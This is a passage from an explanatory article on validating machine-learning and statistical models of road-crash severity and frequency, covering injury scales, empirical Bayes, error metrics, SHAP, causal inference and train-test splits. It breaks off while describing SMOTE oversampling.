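# Validating and accounting for machine-learning crash-severity predictions in road safety

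## What crash-severity predictions are and who uses them

Crash-severity prediction uses statistical and machine-learning models to estimate how badly a road crash injures the people in it, or where and when severe crashes will happen. Road agencies use the estimates to choose which junctions to rebuild, ambulance services to decide who to send, police forces to decide where to patrol, and insurers to set prices and handle claims. Validation means testing the estimates against real outcomes before anyone relies on them. Most models start from the reports that police officers file at the scene, which are the most common source of crash data according to the systematic review *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling* (2025). Researchers also use hospital records, insurance claims and recordings from devices in vehicles.

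### From the police form to a decision

Suppose two cars collide on a wet evening at a city junction with traffic lights. One driver has a broken thigh bone, a passenger complains of neck pain, and the other driver is unhurt. The officer who attends fills in a crash report with the time and place, the light and road surface, the vehicles and their movements, each person's age, seat-belt use and apparent injury, and usually a few sentences on what happened. In the United States, the template for such forms is the *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria*, a voluntary guideline from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that dates from 1998 and reached its sixth edition in 2024. NHTSA says that, ideally, each report then enters a central state database, where staff inspect it and amend it if necessary before analysts use it. However, states keep their own definitions and their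 own thresholds for which crashes to record.

An analyst turns the record into a row of numbers or a paragraph of text and runs a model on it, which gives a probability for each level of injury. In this invented example, the probabilities might be 52% for no injury, 17% for possible injury, 16% for minor injury, 13% for serious injury and 2% for death. Software that reports only the most likely level would return "no apparent injury" and be wrong. But the combined 15% probability of a serious or fatal outcome is more than five times the Tennessee average. *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (Saroj, Govindu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2.7% of 624,392 crashes there were that severe. An agency that flagged every crash with a combined probability above 10% would have flagged this one.

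An analyst can use the prediction to check doubtful injury codes, but it doesn't help the people in this crash, whose injuries the officer has already recorded. The same model might estimate the severity of a new crash before anyone has examined the injured, or help an engineer judge how severe future crashes at this junction are likely to be. If the engineer then proposes separate left-turn lanes, the model's output has influenced a decision about public spending.

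### Two scales of injury

The officer's injury codes come from the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, B for a suspected minor injury, C for a possible injury and O for no apparent injury. *Advancing Application of Data Driven Safety Analysis Task 2*, a memorandum to the US Federal Highway Administration (Himes, Gooch and colleagues, 2024), defines the severity of a crash as the worst injury to anyone involved. The broken thigh is an A, the sore neck a C and the unhurt driver an O, so the whole crash counts as an A, as it would if five people had broken their thighs. Analysts often group K and A crashes together as "KA". KABCO codes come with the police report, so they cover every crash in the database, but an officer rather than a doctor assigns them, and they often differ from hospital findings.

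Hospitals use the Injury Severity Score (ISS). The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation, a health body in New South Wales, Australia, explains how to calculate it. Trained staff grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. They sort the injuries into six body regions, take the highest grade in each region, and add up the squares of the three highest. In the agency's example, a patient has a grade 4 severed artery in the neck, a grade 3 broken femur and a grade 2 abdominal haematoma, which gives 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The patient's grade 3 brain bruise adds nothing because the head and neck form one region, and only the highest grade in each region counts. Any grade 6 injury sets the score to 75, the maximum.

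Clinicians usually call it major trauma when the score is above 15, the cut-off in QxMD's *Injury Severity Score*, an online calculator for doctors. Some field trials use "15 or more". The two thresholds are equivalent because no three of the available squares add up to 15.

The two scales can disagree even when both are applied correctly. The driver whose only injury is a broken thigh is a serious casualty on the police form, but has an ISS of 9, well below the threshold for major trauma. A claim that a model "predicts severe injury" therefore means little unless its developers name the scale and the cut-off. The ISS also becomes available later, because it counts only injuries that have been verified, for example by a scan, an operation or an autopsy. A note reading "possible fracture" does not count. The ISS is therefore used to check predictions afterwards, not to make decisions at the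 roadside.

### Three tasks under one name

People use "crash prediction" for at least three tasks, which need different data and different tests.

A severity model assumes that a crash has happened and estimates how badly it hurt people. The inputs it can use depend on when the estimate is needed. Saroj and colleagues call the task retrospective classification if the input contains information that officers collected during or after the crash, and early prediction only if analysts remove the fields that directly or indirectly reveal the injury. A dispatcher taking the emergency call does not know much of what a finished police record contains, such as the result of an alcohol test.

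A crash-frequency model is about a place and needs no particular crash. Its usual form is the safety performance function (SPF), an equation that gives the average number of crashes a year at a type of site. The Federal Highway Administration's *Introduction to Safety Performance Functions* works through one for collisions between vehicles at urban four-legged junctions with signals, taken from the Highway Safety Manual, the standard American reference:

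Predicted crashes = exp[−10.99 + 1.07 × ln(major-road traffic) + 0.23 × ln(minor-road traffic)]

With 25,000 vehicles a day on the major road and 10,000 on the minor one, the equation gives 7.13 crashes a year. Left-turn lanes on two approaches multiply that by a crash modification factor of 0.81, which lowers the forecast to 5.78 crashes a year, a reduction of 1.35. This equation covers crashes of every severity, and the manual's wider method also splits the total by severity.

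The site's own history matters as well, but it is noisy. Himes and colleagues explain that a run of unusually bad years tends to give way to better ones even if nobody touches the road, an effect called regression to the mean. Engineers correct for it with the empirical Bayes method, which takes a weighted average:

Expected = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed, where w = 1 / (1 + k × total predicted crashes over the study period)

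Here k measures how widely crash counts at real sites vary around the equation's predictions. Suppose the junction had 12 crashes a year for three years and k is 0.1. Then w is about 0.32 and the expected figure is 10.4 crashes a year, between the equation's prediction and the observed 12. The equation may first need rescaling to local conditions. Unadjusted models from the manual overestimated crashes in Oregon by 25 to 80%, depending on the type of road.

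The third task is to make predictions only minutes ahead. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) predicts secondary crashes, which happen in the disturbed traffic behind an earlier crash, on three freeways in Central Florida. The data included 513 secondary crashes among 21,236 crashes over four years. The inputs were speed, volume and lane occupancy from roadside detectors in five-minute intervals, plus weather and road geometry, for segments averaging about 0.4 miles. The combined model identified 91% of secondary crashes at a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

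Earlier models for predicting another crash used the severity of the first as an input. Han and colleagues left it out because police and transport agencies usually need several days to verify it, while the forecast covers the next five to ten minutes. Their model estimates the chance of another crash, not how badly that crash would injure anyone.

### How a model turns a record into probabilities

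Logistic regression is the simplest of the common methods. Each feature of the crash has a weight. The model adds up the weights that apply and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose z starts at −4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of severe injury. If an unbelted occupant adds 1.2 and a side-on collision adds 0.9, z rises to −2.5 and the probability to 7.6%. Real weights come from fitting the formula to past crashes. Anyone can inspect the weights, but an unbelted occupant adds the same 1.2 on a motorway as on a side street unless the analyst builds in the difference by hand.

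Tree ensembles find such combinations on their own. A decision tree is a chain of yes/no splits (belted or not, speed limit above 50 or not) that ends in a small group of similar past crashes, and the share of severe crashes in that group is the estimate. A single tree is unstable, so a random forest grows hundreds of them, each on a random sample of the records and features, and averages their results. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. *Advancements in Machine Learning for Traffic Accident Severity Prediction* (Hamdan and Sipos, 2025) reviews 32 studies, in which random forest was used 18 times, XGBoost 10 times and logistic regression 8 times.

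Language models work on text, which may be the officer's own narrative or a description that software generates from the coded fields. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used generated descriptions of 58,903 crashes from Illinois and Washington State. They turned each record into a prompt with four parts of roughly 100 words each, covering the general setting, the road, the event, and the vehicles and people. They then added the severity classes as special words to the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open language model, and trained it to produce one of them as the next word. Because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, the probabilities of these special words serve as the class probabilities. The Tennessee study used the same design.

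Work on officers' narratives is older. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a progression from keyword rules to topic models, then to trained text classifiers, and then to prompting general-purpose models. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) cites a classifier trained on about 750,000 narratives that assigned injury severity with 84% accuracy. Such figures should be interpreted carefully because a narrative can contain wording that reveals the outcome. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026) examines this problem by masking those phrases.

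Language models can also fill in or check the other fields of a record. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) gave six leading models the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared their codes with the official ones. Agreement was highest on the manner of collision and whether people outside vehicles were involved, and lowest on lighting, road surface and work zones. It varied more between fields than between models.

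### Counting the errors

If 100 out of 10,000 crashes are severe, a model that always predicts "not severe" is 99% accurate but identifies none of the severe crashes.

Now take a model that flags 300 of the crashes as severe, 60 of them correctly. A confusion matrix lays out the four possible results:

| | Flagged as severe | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly severe | 60 | 40 | 100 |
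| Not severe | 240 | 9,660 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly severe crashes that the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged crashes that are truly severe, here 60 of 300, or 20%. Accuracy is 97.2%, which is lower than the useless model's. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here equals 0.30. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one sure case.

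With several classes, macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, so that fatal crashes weigh as much as harmless ones. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. In the Tennessee study, the model that Saroj and colleagues trained on a random sample reached 81.4% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 81.8% on 3,000 unseen crashes. By class, from no apparent injury up to fatal, the F1 scores were 92.4%, 38.7%, 49.2%, 36.4% and 17.4%, which average to a macro-F1 of 46.8%. Since 2,363 of the 3,000 test crashes involved no apparent injury, giving that answer every time would have scored 78.8% accuracy. The trained model beat it by less than three points. (The fatal score rests on only ten crashes, so a different result on one or two would shift it a good deal.)

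Some models predict the same severity for every crash. On the Washington crashes studied by Zhao and colleagues, logistic regression and two kinds of tree ensemble all had exactly the same severity accuracy, 49.2%, as they would if all three had put every crash in the most common class. Zhao and colleagues note that their conventional models tended to predict that class. This is also a reason for caution about the accuracies above 97% that Hamdan and Sipos list for some random forests, because without the share of each class in the data, nobody can tell how much better those models are than one that always predicts the most common class.

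A low false-alarm rate can also mislead when the outcome is rare. According to Han and colleagues, 1 to 2% of freeway crashes lead to another. If their model's 91% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate held for 1,000 new crashes, of which 20 led to another, it would catch 18 of the 20 but raise 196 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten warnings would be correct.

All of these measures are for yes-or-no predictions. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. For example, about 20% of the crashes that a model puts at 20% should be severe. A model can rank crashes perfectly from least to most dangerous and still give each one twice its true probability. A model that gives every crash the average risk of 1% is well calibrated overall but can't tell which crashes are more dangerous. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the scores were too low. Almost 98% of the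 Illinois crashes that the model classed as fatal with a score above 0.6 were fatal.

### Users, and what an error costs each of them

*What are AI Transportation Use Cases*, a list from the US Department of Transportation's ITS JPO, includes hotspot mapping, crash prediction, emergency response and incident prediction. Model errors have different consequences for the people who use each of these applications.

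Road engineers rank sites and have months to do it. After a false alarm, they spend a limited budget on a junction that just had a few bad years, and the scheme looks like a success because the junction improves on its own. A miss leaves a more dangerous site off the list, perhaps until the next funding round. Wrongly recorded crash locations cause both kinds of error, and *Road Crash Analysis and Modeling* cites a study in which about a third of the crash reports put the crash in the wrong place. Even a correct ranking does not show which treatment would prevent injuries.

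Dispatchers have minutes to act. If the model underestimates a crash's severity, a badly hurt person may wait for a second, better-equipped ambulance or go first to a hospital without a trauma team. A false alarm ties up a crew that somebody else may need. Most emergency services would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one severe injury, but not an unlimited number.

A wrong forecast mostly wastes police commanders' patrol hours, but crashes may also occur on the roads left unpatrolled. Police use of forecasts also makes them harder to test later. Speed enforcement tends to go where crash rates are already high, so patrols and crashes appear together in the records. If crashes then decrease on a patrolled road, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrols may have worked.

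Insurers use predictions to price policies and to handle claims. In pricing, errors on individual drivers can cancel out across thousands of policies if the probabilities are right on average. If they are not, some groups of customers pay too much and others cost the company money. Errors in handling individual claims do not cancel out this way. A low estimate can leave an injured person with a slow or inadequate response, and a high one can tie up funds or prompt a needless investigation. Insurers also use "claim severity" to mean the average cost of a claim, which differs from injury severity because a wrecked luxury car with an unhurt driver can cost more than a broken wrist.

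The probability threshold for flagging a crash as severe depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is R times as bad, flagging every crash whose probability of being severe exceeds 1 / (1 + R) minimizes the expected harm from errors. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Deciding which model is better also requires R, in addition to the confusion matrix. In the example of 10,000 crashes, the model that flags 300 avoids 60 misses but raises 240 false alarms, so it is better than always predicting "not severe" if R is above 4 and worse if R is below 4.

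Before validating a model, evaluators have to specify who will act on its predictions, what those people will know at the time, which scale defines "severe", and how much worse one type of error is than the other. A classifier that uses the completed police record might be a decent tool for auditing old crash codes, but its test results are no evidence that it would help a dispatcher, because many of its inputs do not exist yet when the emergency call comes in.

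## Why an accurate prediction need not show how to prevent injury

Suppose a model correctly forecasts four severe crashes at a junction next year. The forecast is for the junction as it stands, so the engineer still doesn't know how many there would be with a lower speed limit or a separate left-turn lane. In *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality*, Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020) argue that models that forecast crashes well may be poor guides to their causes, and vice versa. They also say that analysts often choose a method without fully considering this tradeoff. Their co-author Mohamed Abdel-Aty also co-wrote the machine-learning forecast of secondary crashes by Han and colleagues, so the warning comes partly from within the field.

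### Four kinds of model

Mannering and colleagues compare four approaches. Traditional statistical models are equations, like the safety performance functions in the Highway Safety Manual, that need only data most agencies already have. Users claim that these models both predict and explain crashes, but Mannering and colleagues find both claims weakly supported. Analysts rarely check the forecasts against crash counts from several years later, and the equations leave out many influences on crashes.

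Endogeneity and heterogeneity models correct statistically for some of what the equations leave out. They seem to predict and explain better than traditional models, but they need detailed data and a lot of computation, and are harder to transfer to other places. Data-driven methods, including random forests, neural networks and other machine-learning methods, predict well and can handle the largest datasets but reveal little about causes. Causal-inference models, which are common in economics, are designed to estimate what a change would do. They predict poorly, partly because they typically don't use records of individual crashes and so include few explanatory variables.

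The trade-off exists because predicting injuries and estimating the effect of a safety measure call for different variables. A forecaster can use anything that accompanies severe injury. A deployed airbag is a good predictor because a violent impact both triggers the airbag and hurts the driver, but removing airbags would make injuries worse. Someone estimating the full effect of a speed limit has to leave out drivers' actual speeds, even though they would improve the forecast, because the limit works by slowing drivers down.

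Forecasts can also fail when the underlying causes change. Mannering and colleagues give the example of new safety features that make drivers more confident in bad weather. This changes who is on the road, so a model trained on the earlier mix of drivers becomes less accurate. But they also criticize researchers who accept only causal models. Some of these researchers say that making no prediction is better than using one from a flawed causal model, but Mannering and colleagues say they rarely offer evidence for this.

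### Learning only from crashes that happened

A severity model's training data contain only trips that ended in a crash. Consider a mountain road over equal numbers of clear and snowy days, with invented figures:

| | Clear days | Snowy days |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Crashes | 50 | 60 |
| Severe crashes | 5 | 3 |
| Severe share of crashes | 10% | 5% |
| Severe crashes per 100,000 trips | 5 | 12 |

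A model trained on these 110 crashes would predict that a crash in snow is half as likely to cause severe injury. That prediction is correct and useful to a dispatcher who has just heard of a crash on this road. There are also fewer severe crashes in total in snow, but each trip in snow is 2.4 times as likely to end in one. Snow looks protective because three-quarters of the traffic stays away and the remaining drivers slow down, so most of their crashes are low-speed slides. A highway agency that stopped ploughing because of this prediction would be making a serious mistake. The table also doesn't show what ploughing would achieve, because a clear road would bring back both the traffic and the speed.

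Mannering and colleagues give an example in which snow has the opposite effect on who drives. Drivers who cross a pass in heavy snow may be unusually bold, so a model could attribute injuries to the snow that partly result from their driving. In both cases, the model's weight for snow combines the effect of the weather with the effect of who is driving in it. The same could happen at a dangerous bend if careful drivers choose another route, although Mannering and colleagues know of no study that has measured this.

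How much this distorts severity models is unclear. Even the safest drivers can crash, so a sample of crashes may include the full range of people, and those who crash often may have mostly minor crashes. Once a collision is under way, injuries depend largely on physics. Mannering and colleagues consider the distortion more serious for choices such as wearing a seat belt, and cite studies that have found it in such cases.

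### Choices and missing information

Statisticians call a variable endogenous when it is correlated with influences on the outcome that the model leaves out. Suppose seat belts halve the risk of severe injury in a crash, from 8% to 4% for cautious drivers and from 20% to 10% for aggressive ones. If 90% of belted drivers but only 20% of unbelted drivers are cautious, the overall risks are 4.6% with a belt and 17.6% without. Belts then appear to cut the risk by 74% rather than 50%, because belted drivers are also more likely to be cautious. One remedy is to model belt use and injury severity jointly, allowing the unmeasured influences on the two to be correlated. The resulting estimate is closer to the belt's actual effect, provided the assumed form of that correlation is right.

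Engineers' choices cause the same problem. Agencies tend to install safety measures where there have been many crashes, and *The Development of Crash Modification Factors* (2020), a review for the US Federal Highway Administration, lists this among the main sources of bias in crash-frequency models. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016) gives the example of chevron signs on bends. If the bends with chevrons also have the worst roadside hazards and the model has no data on hazards, its results may suggest that chevrons cause more vehicles to run off the road. The hazards are a confounder, a third factor related to both the treatment and the outcome.

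Unobserved heterogeneity means that the same feature has different effects in different places or on different people, for reasons nobody recorded. A wide shoulder gives a driver room to recover, but it can also make speeding feel safe. A single weight for shoulder width averages its effects across roads where it helps and roads where it does harm. Random-parameters models let the weight vary between roads or crashes, usually by assuming that the weights follow a bell curve. This is more realistic but makes prediction harder for a new road, whose own weight is unknown. Random forests can include a similar adjustment for each group of records, but according to *Capturing Road-Level Heterogeneity in Crash Severity on Rural Two-Lane Highways* (2025), crash-severity researchers appear to have made little use of such methods.

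### What SHAP scores measure

Developers often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to make a complicated model easier to understand. SHAP divides each prediction among the model's inputs:

prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

Here φ₁ is the amount by which the first feature moves this prediction above or below the average, and so on for all p features. A feature's importance is the mean absolute value of its φ over all records. These numbers describe how the model calculates its predictions. They would show the effect of changing a road or a driver's behaviour only if the associations in the model were causal.

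In *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to explain a model built from 2.3 million Ohio vehicle records. The model uses 17 features to separate fatal and suspected serious injuries from all other outcomes. Given one severe and one non-severe case from the test data, it ranks the severe one higher about 85% of the time. Castellani and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the results to identify important variables and design interventions, such as ones for particular road environments or age groups.

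Some of the scores show why this is risky. "Following too close" strongly lowers predicted severity, probably because tailgating mostly leads to rear-end collisions between vehicles travelling in the same direction, which tend to be mild. Tailgating is also the most common contributing circumstance in the Ohio data, at 14.5%, but the model takes the crash as given, so its scores cannot reflect how many crashes tailgating causes. Vehicles with more occupants also have slightly lower predicted severity. Castellani and colleagues suggest that passengers may encourage careful driving, but these vehicles may also make different journeys on different roads.

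The age scores are also hard to interpret. Predicted severity rises with the mean and minimum age of the occupants but falls with the age of the driver. Castellani and colleagues relate the fall to reckless driving by the young. But the vehicles carried 1.35 people on average, so at least 65% of drivers were alone, and a lone driver's age is also the mean and minimum age of the occupants. The score for driver's age therefore means little by itself, because in most vehicles the other two ages change with it.

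Alcohol ranks low, and Castellani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because it is rare in the data. In a linear model that treats its features as independent, a yes/no feature with weight β, present in a share p of records, has an importance of 2p(1 − p)|β|. Officers reported alcohol for 3.3% of vehicles, which gives 0.064|β|, compared with 0.5|β| for a feature present in half of them. Alcohol would need a weight almost eight times as large to rank equally. The ranking also takes no account of alcohol's role in causing crashes. Castellani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the low ranking of alcohol and drugs supports the Safe System approach, which emphasises road design, speed and vehicles over individual fault. The ranking is not evidence for that approach, though the approach may well be right.

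The final model is a logistic regression, so its workings can be inspected, but Castellani and colleagues leave causal inference to future work. SHAP can still help show whether a model relies on an input that it should not have.

### Sites chosen after bad years

Comparing a road with itself before and after a treatment avoids many of these problems, since the bends, the surroundings and most of the drivers stay the same. But agencies usually choose sites because of a recent run of crashes, so regression to the mean can distort the comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues use ten years of simulated crashes at untreated sites to show how large this error can be. The 50 sites with the most crashes in the first five years had 338 in that period and 237 in the next five. A simple comparison gives a crash modification factor (CMF) of 0.699, as if a treatment had prevented 30% of crashes. At the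 100 sites with the fewest crashes, the total rose from 355 to 459, so a useless treatment there would have looked harmful.

The empirical Bayes average of predicted and observed crashes corrects for this, and its weight depends on how much of the difference between sites is luck. Suppose the SPF predicts μ crashes for a type of site. If crashes at each site occur at random around its own long-run average, luck contributes a variance of μ to the counts. Real differences between sites contribute kμ², where k measures how much sites of this type differ from one another. The weight on the prediction is the share due to luck:

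w = μ / (μ + kμ²) = 1 / (1 + kμ)

With k = 0.5 and 6 predicted crashes, luck contributes 6 to the variance and real differences between sites contribute 18, so w = 6/24 = 0.25. If the site had 12 crashes, the estimate is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 12 = 10.5. This means 1.5 of the 12 crashes are put down to bad luck, and the rest are what the site would normally have. If sites of this type were more alike, with k = 0.1, an unusual count would more likely be luck, and the estimate would drop to 8.25.

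In the simulation, empirical Bayes gave a CMF of 0.988 for the 50 worst sites, close to the true value of 1. The CMFs for the other three groups ranged from 0.906 to 1.056, and none differed from 1 by more than chance could explain.

### From crash counts to a crash modification factor

To estimate a CMF this way, analysts first fit an SPF to similar untreated sites and rescale it each year for changes in factors such as weather and crash reporting. They then use empirical Bayes to estimate the expected crashes at each treated site before treatment, and multiply this by the ratio of the SPF's prediction for the period after treatment to its prediction for the period before. The result is an estimate of how many crashes would have occurred without the treatment, which they compare with the number that did occur.

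Suppose the site with 12 observed and 10.5 expected crashes gets new signs. Traffic then falls, and the SPF's prediction for a period of the same length drops 10%, from 6 to 5.4. Without the signs, the site would have had about 10.5 × 0.9 = 9.45 crashes. If 9 occur, the ratio of observed to expected crashes is 0.95, a 5% reduction. Comparing 9 with 12 would have suggested a 25% reduction. One site provides very little evidence, so analysts add up the expected and observed crashes over many sites before taking the ratio, with a small adjustment for uncertainty.

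The choice of method also affects estimates from real data. For better signs and markings at 89 bends in Connecticut, a simple before-and-after comparison gives a CMF of 0.58 for injury and fatal crashes, while empirical Bayes gives 0.75. Srinivasan and colleagues also compared 31 pairs of estimates from seven evaluations. The less careful method, which made only a linear adjustment for traffic, gave the larger crash reduction in 23 of the pairs. In 2011, FHWA reported that most states were still using simple before-and-after comparisons.

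A single CMF for all crashes can hide a change in the kind of crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, the empirical Bayes estimates of the CMF for red-light cameras were 0.83 for angle crashes and 1.45 for rear-end crashes. Whether the cameras reduced injuries depends on how many crashes of each type there were and how severe the injuries were in each.

When too few treated sites have good before-and-after records, analysts compare different sites at one time. In an SPF for rural two-lane roads in the mountains of North Carolina, each extra foot of paved shoulder has a coefficient of −0.0164, so widening a shoulder from three to six feet has a CMF of exp(−0.0164 × 3) = 0.95. But that coefficient is an association between roads and can be confounded in the same way as the chevron signs. Because agencies tend to treat the worst sites, simple before-and-after comparisons overstate a treatment's benefit,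 while comparisons between sites understate it.

Empirical Bayes does not remove every bias. If police step up enforcement at the same bends when the new signs go up, the CMF includes the effects of both. According to FHWA's review, there is also no prescribed way to choose the untreated comparison sites, and researchers have to wait several years for enough crashes. Agencies could avoid much of the difficulty by randomly choosing which eligible sites to treat, but they rarely do. The CMF Clearinghouse, FHWA's database of published factors, includes a star rating for the quality of each factor.

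Because field studies take so long, the University of California's transport institute, UC ITS, trained a machine-learning model on the Clearinghouse to predict CMFs for treatments that nobody has evaluated. It reports reasonable accuracy, but it measured accuracy by agreement with published factors, so the model can also reproduce their errors. The predictions could help an agency decide what to try first, but I would be wary of any benefit-cost calculation that used them in place of a field study.

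### Where prediction is enough

Defenders of machine learning reply that many safety decisions need only a good forecast. This is most convincing for emergency dispatch, where the crew is chosen after the crash and the choice cannot change how severe the impact was. It doesn't matter whether expected severity is lower in snow because of the weather itself or because some drivers stayed home, as long as the pattern in the old records still holds. The model only needs to identify badly hurt people, while medical evidence has to show that they benefit from a better-equipped crew.

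The reply holds for road engineers' first step, deciding where to send investigators, but fails when they use the ranking to decide where to spend money. Suppose one junction expects 10 severe crashes and the best available treatment would prevent 5% of them, while another expects 4 and a treatment there would prevent 40%. Treating the first junction prevents 0.5 crashes and treating the second prevents 1.6. Even a perfect crash forecast would rank the two in the wrong order for spending, because it doesn't include the percentage of crashes each treatment would prevent, which is a causal estimate.

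### Causal machine learning

Defenders of machine learning also reply that it can estimate causal effects. Double machine learning uses one model to predict the treatment from background features and another to predict crashes from the same features. The analyst then checks whether places with more of the treatment than predicted have fewer crashes than predicted. A causal forest grows trees that separate places where the treatment has a large effect from those where it has a small one. Both methods can handle many background features and complicated relationships, but neither can adjust for an unmeasured confounder.

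Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling*, applied both to the Miami area. They divided it into 1,042 squares and measured the greenery in about 228,000 street-view images. After adjusting for the other contents of the images and for social indicators, they found that greener squares had fewer crashes (p = 0.005). The benefit was limited for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. If greener squares also have less traffic than those features capture, the estimated benefit of greenery includes the effect of lighter traffic.

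Machine learning can also supply one part of a conventional causal model. Speeding is endogenous because it causes crashes, and crashes and unmeasured risk-taking also affect speed. Ghalehni and Afghari (2026), in *A hybrid statistical-machine learning methodology for addressing endogeneity and temporal instability*, predicted speeding on 179 km of rural bends in Iran from road and traffic features, then used the predicted speeding in a crash-frequency model. Driving more than 20% over the limit was associated with substantially more crashes. The technique requires features that affect speeding but have no separate effect on crashes. Better prediction helps only with the first requirement, and the shape of a bend probably fails the second because it affects crashes in ways other than through speed.

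Mannering and colleagues wrote in 2020 that crash researchers had rarely used causal-inference models. That is less true now, as six of 13 representative studies in a table by Sun and colleagues use causal inference. None of the six estimates how a change would affect injury severity once a crash has happened. Their outcomes include crash counts, incident duration and traffic speed after a crash.

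One of the six is economist Maike Metz-Peeters's study of German motorways, summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75* (2025). The study covers about half the network in 500-metre segments from 2017 to 2019 and uses a causal forest to compare similar segments with and without a limit. A local limit of 120 km/h (75 mph) was associated with 9% fewer crashes with minor injuries, 26% fewer with severe injuries and 35% fewer fatal crashes. An early version, Metz-Peeters (2022), focuses on 120 km/h because testing the forest on locations absent from its training data requires a limit that occurs in many different places, and only 120 km/h fully met that requirement.

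Metz-Peeters assumes that segments with a speed limit would, without it, have had more crashes than similar unrestricted ones, since authorities tend to impose limits on dangerous stretches. If so, the true reductions are at least as large as the estimates, even if the data omit some confounders. The assumption would fail if limits were common where people already drove carefully, so Metz-Peeters looked for features that might indicate this and left them out where necessary.

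In an older field experiment, conducted between 1974 and 1977, researchers compared a 130 km/h limit with a recommended speed on nearly 1,900 miles of German motorway. They found about 10% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer deaths or severe injuries under the limit. The limit, the cars and the roads were different, so the experiment supports the direction of the new estimates more than their size. A limit on the whole network might slow drivers down everywhere, or it might stop the existing limits from working as warnings of dangerous stretches. Metz-Peeters says that neither observational studies nor local experiments can determine which would happen.

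## Tests on past crash records

The easiest way to check a severity model's predictions is to test it on crashes whose outcomes are already on file. Analysts keep some of the records out of training, run the model on them afterwards, and compare its predictions with the injuries the police recorded. Most published scores for severity models come from tests like this. The scores depend heavily on which crashes the analysts held back and how they processed the data beforehand.

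### Training, validation and test sets

A flexible model can fit its training crashes almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. When Saroj and colleagues trained their language model on 20,000 Tennessee crashes and scored it on the same crashes, its F1 for fatal crashes was 98.5%. A second version, trained on 14,000 of the crashes and scored on 3,000 others, reached 17.4%. The sample contained only 99 fatal crashes, few enough for the first version to memorise.

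Analysts therefore often split the records three ways, for example 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the model. Saroj and colleagues saved a copy of their model every 25 training steps and kept the one with the best F1 on the validation crashes. The chosen version's validation score is biased upward, because it was chosen partly for happening to do well on those crashes. If 20 versions all had a true recall of 50% and made their errors independently, the best of them would still score about 59% on a set with 100 severe crashes. The test set gives a score without this bias if analysts use it only once, at the end.

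Keeping the test set out of model selection is hard when there are many models to compare. Majidi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives*, built 102 models for Kentucky, from 17 sets of roads, three tree-based methods and two ways of turning officers' narratives into numbers. They used a 70/15/15 split, but then compared scores on the test sets to choose the best model for each type of road. For urban two-lane roads, the six candidates had macro-F1 scores between 0.611 and 0.644. The top score came from the model for all roads, tested on people injured on all roads, while the specialised model's 0.630 came from urban two-lane roads alone. To find the best model for urban two-lane roads, they would have to score all six on the same people.

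Small test sets make scores depend more on chance. The Tennessee model's F1 of 17.4% on ten fatal crashes could mean, for instance, that it flagged 13 crashes as fatal and was right about two. In that case, one more correct flag would have raised the F1 to 25%. A recall of two in ten is also statistically compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In Kentucky, the test set for one type of urban multilane road had 185 people and a single death. The fatal F1 there was 0.667 with one way of processing the narratives and 1.000 with the other, because the first produced one false alarm.

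Cross-validation makes better use of scarce cases than a single test set. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. If there are 100 severe crashes, the model is tested on all 100, compared with about 15 in a single 15% test set. This takes five training runs instead of one, which is a lot of computation for a large language model. Analysts who also tune the model need a further split inside each round, or the tuning will bias the score.

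Any split also has to keep related records together. The Kentucky data have one record per person, and everyone in a crash shares the same police narrative. If the driver's record goes into the training set and the passenger's into the test set, the model is tested on a narrative it has already seen in training, paired with the driver's injuries. Majidi and colleagues stratified their split so that each part had the same mix of injuries, but they don't describe keeping the occupants of a crash together. Assigning all the records from a crash to the same set would remove the problem. For a crash-frequency model with one record per road segment per year, all of a segment's years should go in the same set, unless the model is meant to forecast later years for known segments.

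### Artificial severe crashes

Fatal crashes make up only 0.53% of the Tennessee records. A common remedy for such imbalance is oversampling, which means adding severe crashes to the training data until the classes are of similar size. The simplest version copies real severe crashes. The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) makes new ones. It takes a severe crash, finds the severe crashes most similar to it, picks one of these at random, and puts an artificial crash somewhere on the line between the two:

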